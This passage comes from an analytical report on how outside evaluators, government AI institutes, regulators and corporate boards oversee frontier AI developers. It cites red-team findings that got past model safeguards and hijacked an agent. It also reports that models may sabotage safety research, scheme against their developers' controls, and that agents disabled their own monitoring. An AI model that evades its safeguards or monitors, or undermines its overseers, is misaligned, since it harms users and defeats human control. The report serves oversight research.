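| OpenAI and METR | Records and intermediate versions of a model from OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Two assessments planned | None |
| OpenAI and Transluce | A handful of models and selected tests of their alignment | Six weeks | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
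| OpenAI and Goodfire | The internal workings of models | First phase of a collaboration | Resembles contract work, in Mowshowitz's view |

Goodfire's role is the least like an audit. Its researchers will mainly help OpenAI's staff monitor and debug training, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down.

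The public knows more about the detailed terms of three of the agreements.

| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of staff | A small team under an enforceable contract, kept apart from METR's other staff | Six people from Apollo | OpenAI must approve each person |
| Talks with employees | Anthropic encourages staff to speak as they would to a colleague working on alignment | Free discussion only with pre-approved staff | None among the listed terms |
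| Redactions | Only set categories, but Anthropic decides what belongs in them | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Disclosure of limits | METR can describe its access and say whether redactions were justified | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions | Transluce will list what it requested and what OpenAI refused |
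| Disputes | Anthropic has the last word on redactions | OpenAI's general procedure for disputes | OpenAI executives, then the board's safety committee |

OpenAI's terms are much tighter, and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. The pilot examines one set of tests on a few models, so it probably falls short of level 2 as Brundage and colleagues describe it. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027. METR's position at Anthropic comes closer to level 2, since the team can watch how the company trains models and whether the company's safeguards work.

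### Why developers limit access

An evaluator may work for several competitors in the same year. Anthropic therefore withholds its model architecture from METR, comparing the team to bank examiners, who also see the affairs of rival firms. It argues that leaked architecture details would do a lot of damage and that knowing them is usually of little help in assessing risk. Anthropic says staff can share them, with explicit internal approval, when they are relevant to risk. This exception matters because architecture can affect safety directly, as the design of OpenAI's Astra reportedly does.

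The fear of leaks is reasonable. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public AI models in March and used up a substantial amount of its credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. Developers have security failures too, so the risk of leaks is a reason to protect shared information well, not to refuse to share it.

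OpenAI also restricts evaluators' conversations with its employees. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, according to NPR. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all. She said employees help evaluators find their blind spots. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI responded that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

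Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an employee mentions that a monitoring tool was off for a week. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the records. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI for confirmation. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report only the refusal and how it limited Apollo's conclusions.

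The rule has a sensible purpose, because employees can be wrong about their own company. But a formal confirmation can also be wrong, as Anthropic's first answer to METR about training pressure was, and the rule lets OpenAI withhold employee testimony that could correct the error. The rule may also add to any reluctance to speak that Korbak's dismissal caused, because staff know that managers will hear about any important remark.

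### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic is an early result of giving auditors deeper access. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR used Anthropic's models for free, mainly to analyse the data.

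METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main evidence was a combined score from many benchmarks, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

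The result depended on how METR did the calculation. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR suggested that the lower figure might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, research without AI would be running at about 1.2 times the original pace. Lorica (2026) pointed out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team was confident that growth in computing power did not explain the change. He also noted that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

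Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its broad conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

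Anthropic's reason for the redactions is partly safety. If the redacted evidence shows how to speed up AI research, publishing it could help rivals do the same, which would increase the risk METR was assessing. But Anthropic would also want to keep such methods secret for commercial reasons, and outsiders can't tell which motive led to a particular redaction. A second evaluator with the same access could check whether each redaction served the stated purpose.

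The assessment was influential anyway. NPR reported that it had raised concern about how close companies were to letting AI build more powerful AI by itself, and that some people in the field were calling for new regulation. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that it had led many people to expect faster progress. These readers trusted METR's judgement without seeing most of the evidence. One month is too short a time to tell whether Anthropic changed anything because of the assessment.

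### The right to disclose limits

Evaluators have responded to redactions by asking for the right to describe the conditions they worked under. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats OpenAI's agreement to it as essential to the pilot. Transluce will document its conditions using a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum.

Evaluators' right to mention important redactions makes a favourable report more informative. Without it, a reassuring report could mean that the developer removed nothing or that it removed all the bad news. If evaluators have this right and say there were no important redactions, readers who trust them can rule out the second possibility. The right also gives the developer a reason to redact less, because it may be embarrassed if the report mentions a large redaction.

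However, readers learn only that evidence is missing, not what it contains. The missing evidence can suggest a higher risk. Anthropic redacted nothing from the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but its own public risk report left out examples of past bad behaviour by models. After reading these in the private version, the reviewers thought that two ways models could sabotage safety research were more likely than the public version suggested. They recommended that Anthropic publish four of the items it had removed.

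Transluce has agreed not to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, a restriction that may matter more than redactions. If Transluce found a serious problem in a model like the prototype behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, it could tell the board's safety committee, which will receive its complete findings, but not the public.

An informal promise gives evaluators less protection than a written right. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve. METR understood that the staff would check only for confidential information, and it changed no conclusions at their request. But it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight", because OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. Such an understanding may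 break down when a company receives a finding that could delay a release or appear in a lawsuit.

### Objections to relying on evaluators

Even an evaluator with good access may have no power to make a developer act. Transluce's published terms don't require OpenAI to accept recommendations or explain why it rejects them. Evaluators can warn the public and the board, but they can't stop a training run, and a company that dislikes the results can decline to invite them again. Critics can reasonably worry that developers will get credit for an audit without having to act on its findings.

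Evaluators can also miss whatever the developer has forgotten to mention. SecureBio reviewed the chemical and biological sections of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It received the unredacted report and 110 pages of additional material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 questions over two months. In July, SecureBio publicly agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk from Opus 4.6. A month later, Anthropic raised its estimate because it had overlooked the contractor platforms. A reviewer who starts from a company's document will find it hard to ask about a system the document leaves out. Access to internal tools and conversations would give the reviewer a better chance of noticing it.

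Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face inquiry, doubts that auditing is the right approach for now. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove. Scientists have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape control, and good scores on an alignment test may only show that training taught the model to pass it. Cotra thinks outsiders should work more like scientists, who come up with their own hypotheses and look for evidence.

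Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of that evidence as they can. Competitors could then copy safety methods that work, which they can't easily do through private channels. Outside scientists, who have less to gain from moving fast, could help set standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, because a verdict alone makes it hard to tell a demanding evaluator from one that is too friendly with its client.

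She concedes that redactions and lack of time make full openness impossible. In the Hugging Face report, for instance, METR explained its methods but did not publish its prompts or code. The Anthropic assessment was further from her ideal because the company removed most of the key evidence.

Cotra's objection is strongest against audits of broad statements, such as a claim that risk is "low". Developers can make narrower claims. In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), the organisation proposes four that a developer should be able to make about "subversion", meaning a model's attempts to undermine the way its developer aligns and controls it or its successors:

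- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests find no tendency towards it.
- No model attempted it while staff were using the model internally.
- The developer would detect reasoning that led to it.

These claims are specific enough for an evaluator to look for counterexamples. OpenAI adopted a version of them for its pilot with Apollo. The pilot then turned into a dispute about how much evidence Apollo would see.

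### Apollo's dispute with OpenAI

When OpenAI announced the pilot on 16 November, it said Apollo would assess the four claims in two stages. For the first stage, it promised access to selected public and unreleased models, versions saved during training, training data, test results, monitoring systems and records of behaviour the monitors had flagged. Apollo could also talk to researchers and would have the tools and computing power to run its own tests. The plan included one public report on training and another on testing, internal use and detection.

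In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He said the company was disappointed by an "attempt to influence decision making" while the two sides were still talking. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reported both statements and quoted OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, who told Axios that the company had "walked the walk" on safety.

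Nightingale sided with Apollo. It wrote in a memo that OpenAI was offering less than it had announced in November, and that the announcement had already fallen short of Altman's promise of employee-like access. Nightingale judged the access insufficient to assess the claims Apollo was supposed to examine. According to EconoTimes, Apollo had said earlier that the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

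The two accounts may be compatible. Chen spoke of "initial" access, so OpenAI may have planned to start with one part of one model's training and add more later. In its November announcement, OpenAI also promised only "selected" material, so it could decide how much to share. But it described several models and kinds of records as part of the first stage. If Meinke is right about what OpenAI now offers, the company has narrowed the plan it announced. Friar did not address the scope in her answer. OpenAI and Apollo could resolve much of the disagreement by publishing the part of their agreement that defines the scope.

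The scope matters because a few records can disprove Apollo's four claims but can't confirm them. If Apollo found that one part of one model's training rewarded subversion, the first claim would be false. If it found nothing, other parts of the training, or other models, might still have rewarded it. The third claim concerns what models did while staff were using them, which training records don't show. A narrow assessment would therefore probably end with no definite finding, which a careless reader could mistake for reassurance.

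Apollo's complaint was an early use of its right to discuss the limits on its work in public. It spoke less than three weeks after the announcement, when OpenAI could still widen the access, rather than months later in a final report. Chen's reply suggests that OpenAI saw this as a negotiating tactic, and it may have been one. Apollo could also lose future work by speaking out if developers prefer quieter evaluators. Standard terms like those Brundage and colleagues propose would reduce that risk, because a developer would have to offer the next evaluator the same conditions.

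OpenAI also has a political reason to make the pilot credible. Faisal reports that the company has resisted government-led oversight, arguing that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate frontier models, and has offered outside groups such as Apollo as the alternative. On 5 December, Apollo and OpenAI were still negotiating.

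## Findings of government safety institutes and regulators

Unlike private evaluators, some government agencies can demand information from a company, fine it or stop it from offering a product. The government institutes that test AI models have none of these powers, but developers may cooperate with them partly because other agencies have those powers.

### How the institutes obtain models and report findings

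The US AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The agreements gave it access to both companies' new models before and after public release, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). NIST, the standards agency that houses the institute, said it also planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with its British counterpart. Many other leading developers joined in May 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank.

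Developers decide whether to give the British and American institutes a model to test, which safeguards to switch off for the test, and how much to reveal about the model's design. The testers report weaknesses directly to the developer. No British or American law requires a developer to submit a model to either institute, respond to the findings, or fix the weaknesses.

The institutes can publish results, as they did in late 2024 with joint reports on a Claude model and on OpenAI's o1. But when they described their work on safeguards in September 2025, they left the companies under review to write most of the public account. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* is a few paragraphs long and refers readers to posts by Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST did the same, though it confirmed that CAISI's work had led to "concrete security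 improvements".

An institute does not need the developer's agreement to test a model that anyone can download. In 2025 CAISI, an American agency, tested models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and published a critical report. CAISI may find it easier to criticise a Chinese company than one that gives it unreleased models to test.

### What the companies say they fixed

The table draws on two accounts published on 12 September 2025: OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

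| Testers | What they tested | Weaknesses | Company's response | Time to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer | Two security flaws that could let an attacker take over a user's session | Fixed both | One business day |
| British institute | OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse | More than a dozen reported vulnerabilities | Changed the product, its enforcement of the rules and its filters | Not stated |
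| Both institutes | Anthropic's filters for harmful requests | Several ways to disguise a request | Patched some, and redesigned the safeguards after one | Not stated |

CAISI at first thought the flaws in ChatGPT Agent were useless to attackers because of the product's other protections. Its team then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the AI itself, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI had already released the product, and it fixed the flaws quickly, which protected current users.

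The British institute tested OpenAI's biological safeguards from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August. The two sides met about once a week, and OpenAI strengthened its prototypes between rounds of attacks. OpenAI also gave the testers advantages that real attackers would not have, such as turning off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Some of the weaknesses would therefore have been much harder for an outsider to find. OpenAI says the institute believes the safeguards became substantially stronger.

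Anthropic made the most far-reaching change in either account. The testers had found a general method of getting past its filters, and the company says it restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attacks instead of blocking only that method.

These are fairly convincing examples of companies acting on outside criticism, because a company can't have planned to fix a flaw it didn't know about. Someone else might have found the same flaws later, but the institutes at least sped up the repairs. The findings were also easy to accept, because engineers could reproduce the attacks.

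Neither company mentions a finding that it rejected or a release that it delayed. OpenAI says that some of the British reports led to each type of repair, but not how many led to none. If the institute had sent 14 reports, for example, OpenAI could have published the same description whether it had acted on nine of them or all 14. The institutes could publish the number of serious findings still open after 90 days without revealing how the attacks worked.

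### Silicon Valley Bank's 31 open findings

Bank supervisors have far more power than the AI institutes. They can examine a bank without its consent and take enforcement action if it does not fix its problems. Yet when Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from the Federal Reserve, about three times as many as similar banks had.

The Federal Reserve calls its formal findings "matters requiring attention", or "matters requiring immediate attention" if they are urgent. Of the 31 findings it listed, 12 were urgent, including one open since June 2020. The oldest of the 31 dated from June 2019, but about half were less than a year old. Some problems take longer than a year to fix, so the number of open findings overstates how much the bank had ignored.

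The bank had invested its customers' deposits mainly in long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose. Most of the deposits were uninsured, and worried customers withdrew more than $40 billion in one day. Six of the open findings concerned the bank's ability to meet withdrawals, but only one concerned interest rates. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, supervisors had noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk, but until November 2022 they raised them only as informal advice.

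The Federal Reserve's review blamed the bank's managers and directors first. The board often treated supervisors' findings as a compliance exercise. When the bank exceeded its own limit for interest-rate risk, managers changed the assumptions in their model instead of reducing the risk. An AI developer could similarly redefine a danger threshold that its model had crossed.

### Why supervisors did not enforce the findings

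Supervisors told the bank in 2021 to expect an enforcement agreement over its information technology, then dropped the idea because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. They later spent more than seven months preparing another agreement, which covered the board, risk management and the bank's ability to meet withdrawals. The bank failed before they delivered it.

The review found several reasons for the delay:

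- Staff felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before acting, although no written policy required this.
- Supervisors in San Francisco usually sought agreement from the Federal Reserve's staff in Washington before changing a rating.
- The bank had received a satisfactory rating in July 2021. When supervisors found six basic faults that November, they doubted that it was reasonable to change the rating so soon.
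- Scheduled hours of supervision fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, while the bank grew rapidly.

Michael Barr, who led the review, had succeeded the official whose policies it partly blamed. Testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023) disputed the review's diagnosis, arguing that supervisors had become distracted from the main dangers to banks and were behaving more like management consultants. On this view, tougher supervision alone would not help.

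Many of the findings concerned computer systems and access controls, which gives this argument some support. But supervisors also moved slowly on the more important problems. The bank repeatedly failed its own test of whether it could survive heavy withdrawals, and the shortfall broke a binding regulation. Supervisors accepted the bank's description of the shortfall as "operational" when they should have demanded immediate action.

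The Federal Reserve acknowledges that it is hard to tell from one failure how much each cause mattered. Still, the case shows that official status and legal powers are not enough if supervisors keep waiting for more evidence. It also supports ranking findings by seriousness, since a company with 31 open findings can show progress by closing the easy ones. Supervisors' findings are normally confidential, so the bank's customers could not press it to act, although publishing them might have led customers to withdraw their money sooner. AI institutes have less reason to worry that publishing a warning will cause the failure it describes.

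### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using two versions of the same underlying model that Anthropic had released three days earlier. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both versions for everyone.

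The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon who had got around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic complied with the government's order to suspend access to Fable 5 but rejected the reasoning. It said weaker models could do the same work and the government's letter contained no specific details of the danger (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026)).

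Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the work with Anthropic had produced "significant progress". The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

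In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the Commerce Department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, as well as staff time and computing power. It said some of this continued existing work.

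The order got results in 18 days, even though Anthropic did not accept the finding behind it. Anthropic might have blocked the technique anyway, since it regularly fixes reported weaknesses, but the order probably made the company act faster and promise more.

It is less clear that the public became safer. If weaker models could do the same work, blocking it in Fable 5 would hardly slow an attacker. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but it also says that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did think this of the old safeguards, its technical judgement gave little support to its parent department's decision.

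Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the government for acting after the model's release, without a formal testing process or an agreed threshold for danger. It added that the government's already poor relationship with Anthropic made it hard to tell whether safety was the real reason. Anthropic supports a legal power to block unsafe models, as long as the process is transparent and based on technical facts.

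Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for rating methods of bypassing safeguards. The scale measures how much a method adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. Amazon's method would presumably score low on the first measure. A shared scale could narrow such disputes before the government withdraws a model, but developers should not write the scale alone, because they have an interest in setting a high threshold for action.

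### The "voluntary" framework

Ten days before the withdrawal, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI. It called for a voluntary framework under which developers would offer their most capable models to the government up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) explains that the National Security Agency would run classified tests under the new arrangements.

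The order says that it does not create a licensing system. According to Just Security, a legal publication, Trump could not lawfully have created one without authority from an existing law or a new act of Congress. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argues that the order contained the right structure but should have made it mandatory.

After Anthropic lost its newest product to government action, other developers found it harder to treat the government's requests as optional. Within about two weeks, OpenAI had agreed to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, though Altman wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". OpenAI may also have had its own reasons to be careful.

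The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but kept it private, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress. The think tank considers the framework voluntary in name only. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing them with other governments. If it does prevent this, the British institute could lose early access to American models. As long as the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell what the government asks developers to change or whether they comply.

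### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face. He alleges that the company misled the public about its safety practices and developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards. He wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

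According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 to the public (Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026)). Bonta's office had subpoenaed the company on 30 September. If the figures are right, investigators learned of about three times as many incidents as OpenAI had chosen to publish. OpenAI might reply that the other incidents were minor, or that the two numbers count different things.

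The suit seeks up to $2,500 from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and its business arm, for every violation of California's unfair competition law. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be much larger if the court counted each misleading statement or affected customer separately. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than the penalties, but the case may take years.

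OpenAI responded that California was singling it out for a problem that every major developer has found. It pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since the break-in, and said it would keep working with Bonta's office.

The lawsuit could affect how open other developers are about their mistakes. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had been able to disable monitoring, so other developers' lawyers might conclude that publishing less is safer. But the complaint also accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little, which gives developers a reason to publish more.

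### Legal duties on outside assessment

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require them to hire evaluators or follow their recommendations. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed that requirement. A developer that uses no outside evaluators can apparently comply by saying so, though doing so might embarrass it.

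The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't explicitly require outside testing, but the code of practice that accompanies it calls for independent external evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show another way that they comply with the Act.

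The EU's AI Office can also demand access to a model and evaluate it, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. The European Commission, which the office belongs to, can require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are four months old, so it is too early to judge how well they work.

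| Body | How it gets access or information | How it can require a change |
|---|---|---|
| British AI Security Institute | Agreement | It can't |
| CAISI | Agreement | It can't, but its parent department has used export controls |
| California's attorney general | Subpoena | By winning a court order |
| EU AI Office | Legal demand | Through the Commission's powers to order changes or withdrawal |

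Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals in the US Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. None of the proposals has become law.

### Voluntary access or legal powers

The 2025 tests support the view that voluntary arrangements encourage companies to be open. OpenAI built special versions of its systems for the British testers and let them read the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. Anthropic gave testers a record of weaknesses it knew about and, at critical times, talked to them every day. A court can order a company to hand over documents but would struggle to compel this level of help from its engineers.

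Legal powers can also be abused. The James Madison Institute warns that any administration could use a power to block models for political ends, and the doubts about the government's motives in June are a reason to take that warning seriously.

However, a developer can ignore a finding that nobody can enforce. The fixes in the 2025 accounts don't show otherwise, because the companies also wanted them. A better test would be whether a developer follows an institute's recommendation to delay a release for three months. Neither company mentioned receiving such a recommendation.

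OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* calls for the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced systems and for a stronger CAISI. This seems to conflict with reports that OpenAI has resisted government-led oversight, arguing that the government lacks expertise, unless the company means that CAISI must build that expertise first. OpenAI also wants a single national system, which could spare it from following different state laws.

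Combining testing and punishment in one department may discourage developers from disclosing weaknesses, because the Commerce Department could use what they show CAISI to withdraw a product. There is no evidence yet that companies have become less frank, and Anthropic promised more access after the withdrawal. American aviation addresses a similar risk by letting pilots report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them. The regulator generally agrees not to use the reports to punish pilots.

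AI testing could work in a similar way. An institute would report privately to the developer and help with repairs. A separate regulator would learn of a serious problem only if the developer had not fixed it by a set date. The regulator would then have to act or publish its reasons for not acting. Without that requirement, it could keep collecting evidence for months, as the Federal Reserve did with Silicon Valley Bank.

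## Boards and safety committees

A board of directors can order changes that evaluators and government institutes can only recommend. It can demand a written answer to a criticism, hold back a release, commission an independent review or replace the chief executive. But directors work part-time, and they often learn about a criticism from the managers it concerns.

### How a finding reaches the board

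At OpenAI, an outside evaluator's finding may pass through three layers of employees before the board sees it. Outside evaluators usually deal with a developer's technical staff. At OpenAI, serious evidence then goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders. Under the company's 2025 Preparedness Framework, this group advises the chief executive, or someone he appoints, who decides whether to release a model. The board's Safety and Security Committee can ask for information and reverse the decision.

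Outside criticism can weaken on its way to a board even if everyone who relays it is honest. After METR's May 2026 review, for example, a manager could truthfully have told Anthropic's board that METR agreed the risk was low without mentioning that METR found the company's evidence inadequate.

OpenAI received 22 outside recommendations about gpt-oss-120b alone, so someone has to select what directors read. A company could limit the harm from this selection by sending directors every finding above a certain level of seriousness, in the reviewer's own words. Similarly, Anthropic's 2025 safety policy required executives to share their decision and any outside feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead with a more capable model.

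The easiest way for directors to look into a serious finding is to ask managers about it, but a manager who has misunderstood the problem will pass on the misunderstanding. Anthropic's first answer to METR about how it had trained its models' reasoning was wrong for this reason. An independent review gives directors a second opinion but takes weeks, so they may have to delay the release to use it. The most drastic option is to replace the chief executive. OpenAI's directors fired theirs in 2023, but he soon returned to the job.

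### What Delaware law requires

OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated in Delaware, where directors have a legal duty to oversee the company. The duty is named after *Caremark*, a 1996 case about a health care company that had paid about $250 million over unlawful payments to doctors. The judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure the company has a system for bringing them important information.

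Delaware's Supreme Court confirmed in 2006 that directors can breach this duty by failing to set up any such system, or by setting one up and then consciously ignoring the information it produces. Both require bad faith, so a director who considers a warning and makes a poor decision has not breached the duty.

Shareholders rarely won lawsuits accusing directors of failing to oversee a company, but *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made it easier to bring one. Blue Bell Creameries had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Its board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety. Managers had received reports of contamination, but the board's minutes did not show that they had told the directors. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because food safety was "mission critical" to a company that made only ice cream.

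A lower Delaware court applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. No committee of Boeing's board was responsible for aircraft safety, and directors relied on whatever managers chose to report. The court also treated the first crash as a warning the board had ignored. According to the shareholders' complaint, the chief executive had told directors that press reports of Boeing withholding information from customers were untrue.

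Both cases settled before trial, Blue Bell's for $60 million and Boeing's for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. The courts had ruled only that the shareholders' allegations, if true, could amount to a breach.

Severe misuse or loss of control is plausibly as critical to a frontier AI developer as listeria is to an ice cream company. If so, its board needs a regular way to hear about these risks. Once directors receive a written warning, they can no longer say they did not know about the risk. They don't have to agree with the warning, but they should discuss it, get an answer from management, record their decision and check later what happened.

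Written warnings also leave evidence. Since Delaware changed its law in 2025, shareholders who investigate a board before suing can generally see only formal records, such as minutes and papers prepared for directors. These would include a report sent to the board but not a phone call to an executive. Lawyers may therefore prefer to keep warnings informal. The Blue Bell ruling makes that risky, because directors can also be liable if they never set up a way to hear about a critical danger.

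The duty is weaker than it may seem, particularly where the danger is not illegal. Shareholders of SolarWinds, a software company, sued its directors after hackers used its product to attack its customers. A Delaware court dismissed the case in 2022. The judge accepted that cybersecurity was critical to the business, but ruled that the shareholders had not shown that the company had broken the law or that the directors had acted in bad faith. Many findings about AI concern dangers that no law addresses, although California's SB 53 can now make it illegal for a developer to violate its own safety framework.

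The duty also protects the company, not the public. Shareholders sue on the company's behalf, and any money recovered usually goes to the company. Anthropic and OpenAI's business arm are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated mission, but only shareholders, not people harmed by an AI model, can sue them for getting that balance wrong. In a private company, the shareholders who sue must own at least 2% of the shares, which would be worth about $19 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough.

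### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's directors have already used their strongest power, which is to fire the chief executive. In November 2023, four of the six members of the nonprofit board that controlled the company removed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley.

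The directors had the legal right to fire Altman, but they could not keep the company together without him. They gave the public and staff few details. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned, and Sutskever joined them. Employees also stood to make money from a planned share sale that the crisis put in doubt. Altman returned within five days, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors to stay on the board.

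The directors depended on insiders for their evidence. Sutskever later testified that he had used a disappearing email to send the three outside directors a 52-page memo about Altman. Much of the evidence came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Sutskever had not told Altman about the discussions because he feared that Altman would find a way to make them disappear.

Toner said in 2024 that OpenAI's board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Weeks before the board dismissed him, Altman also complained to her about a research paper she had co-written that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's.

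The crisis is limited evidence of how a board would act on an outside safety finding, because no such finding prompted it. A committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In 2024 the firm concluded that a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety, had caused the crisis. It also found that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

But the crisis does show that the right to dismiss a chief executive gives a board little power if employees can follow him to a rich investor. Directors would probably find it easier to delay one model than to replace the chief executive, since few employees would resign over a month of further tests. They would also need to explain their reasons, which the 2023 board largely failed to do. An independent report that they could publish would help.

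### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

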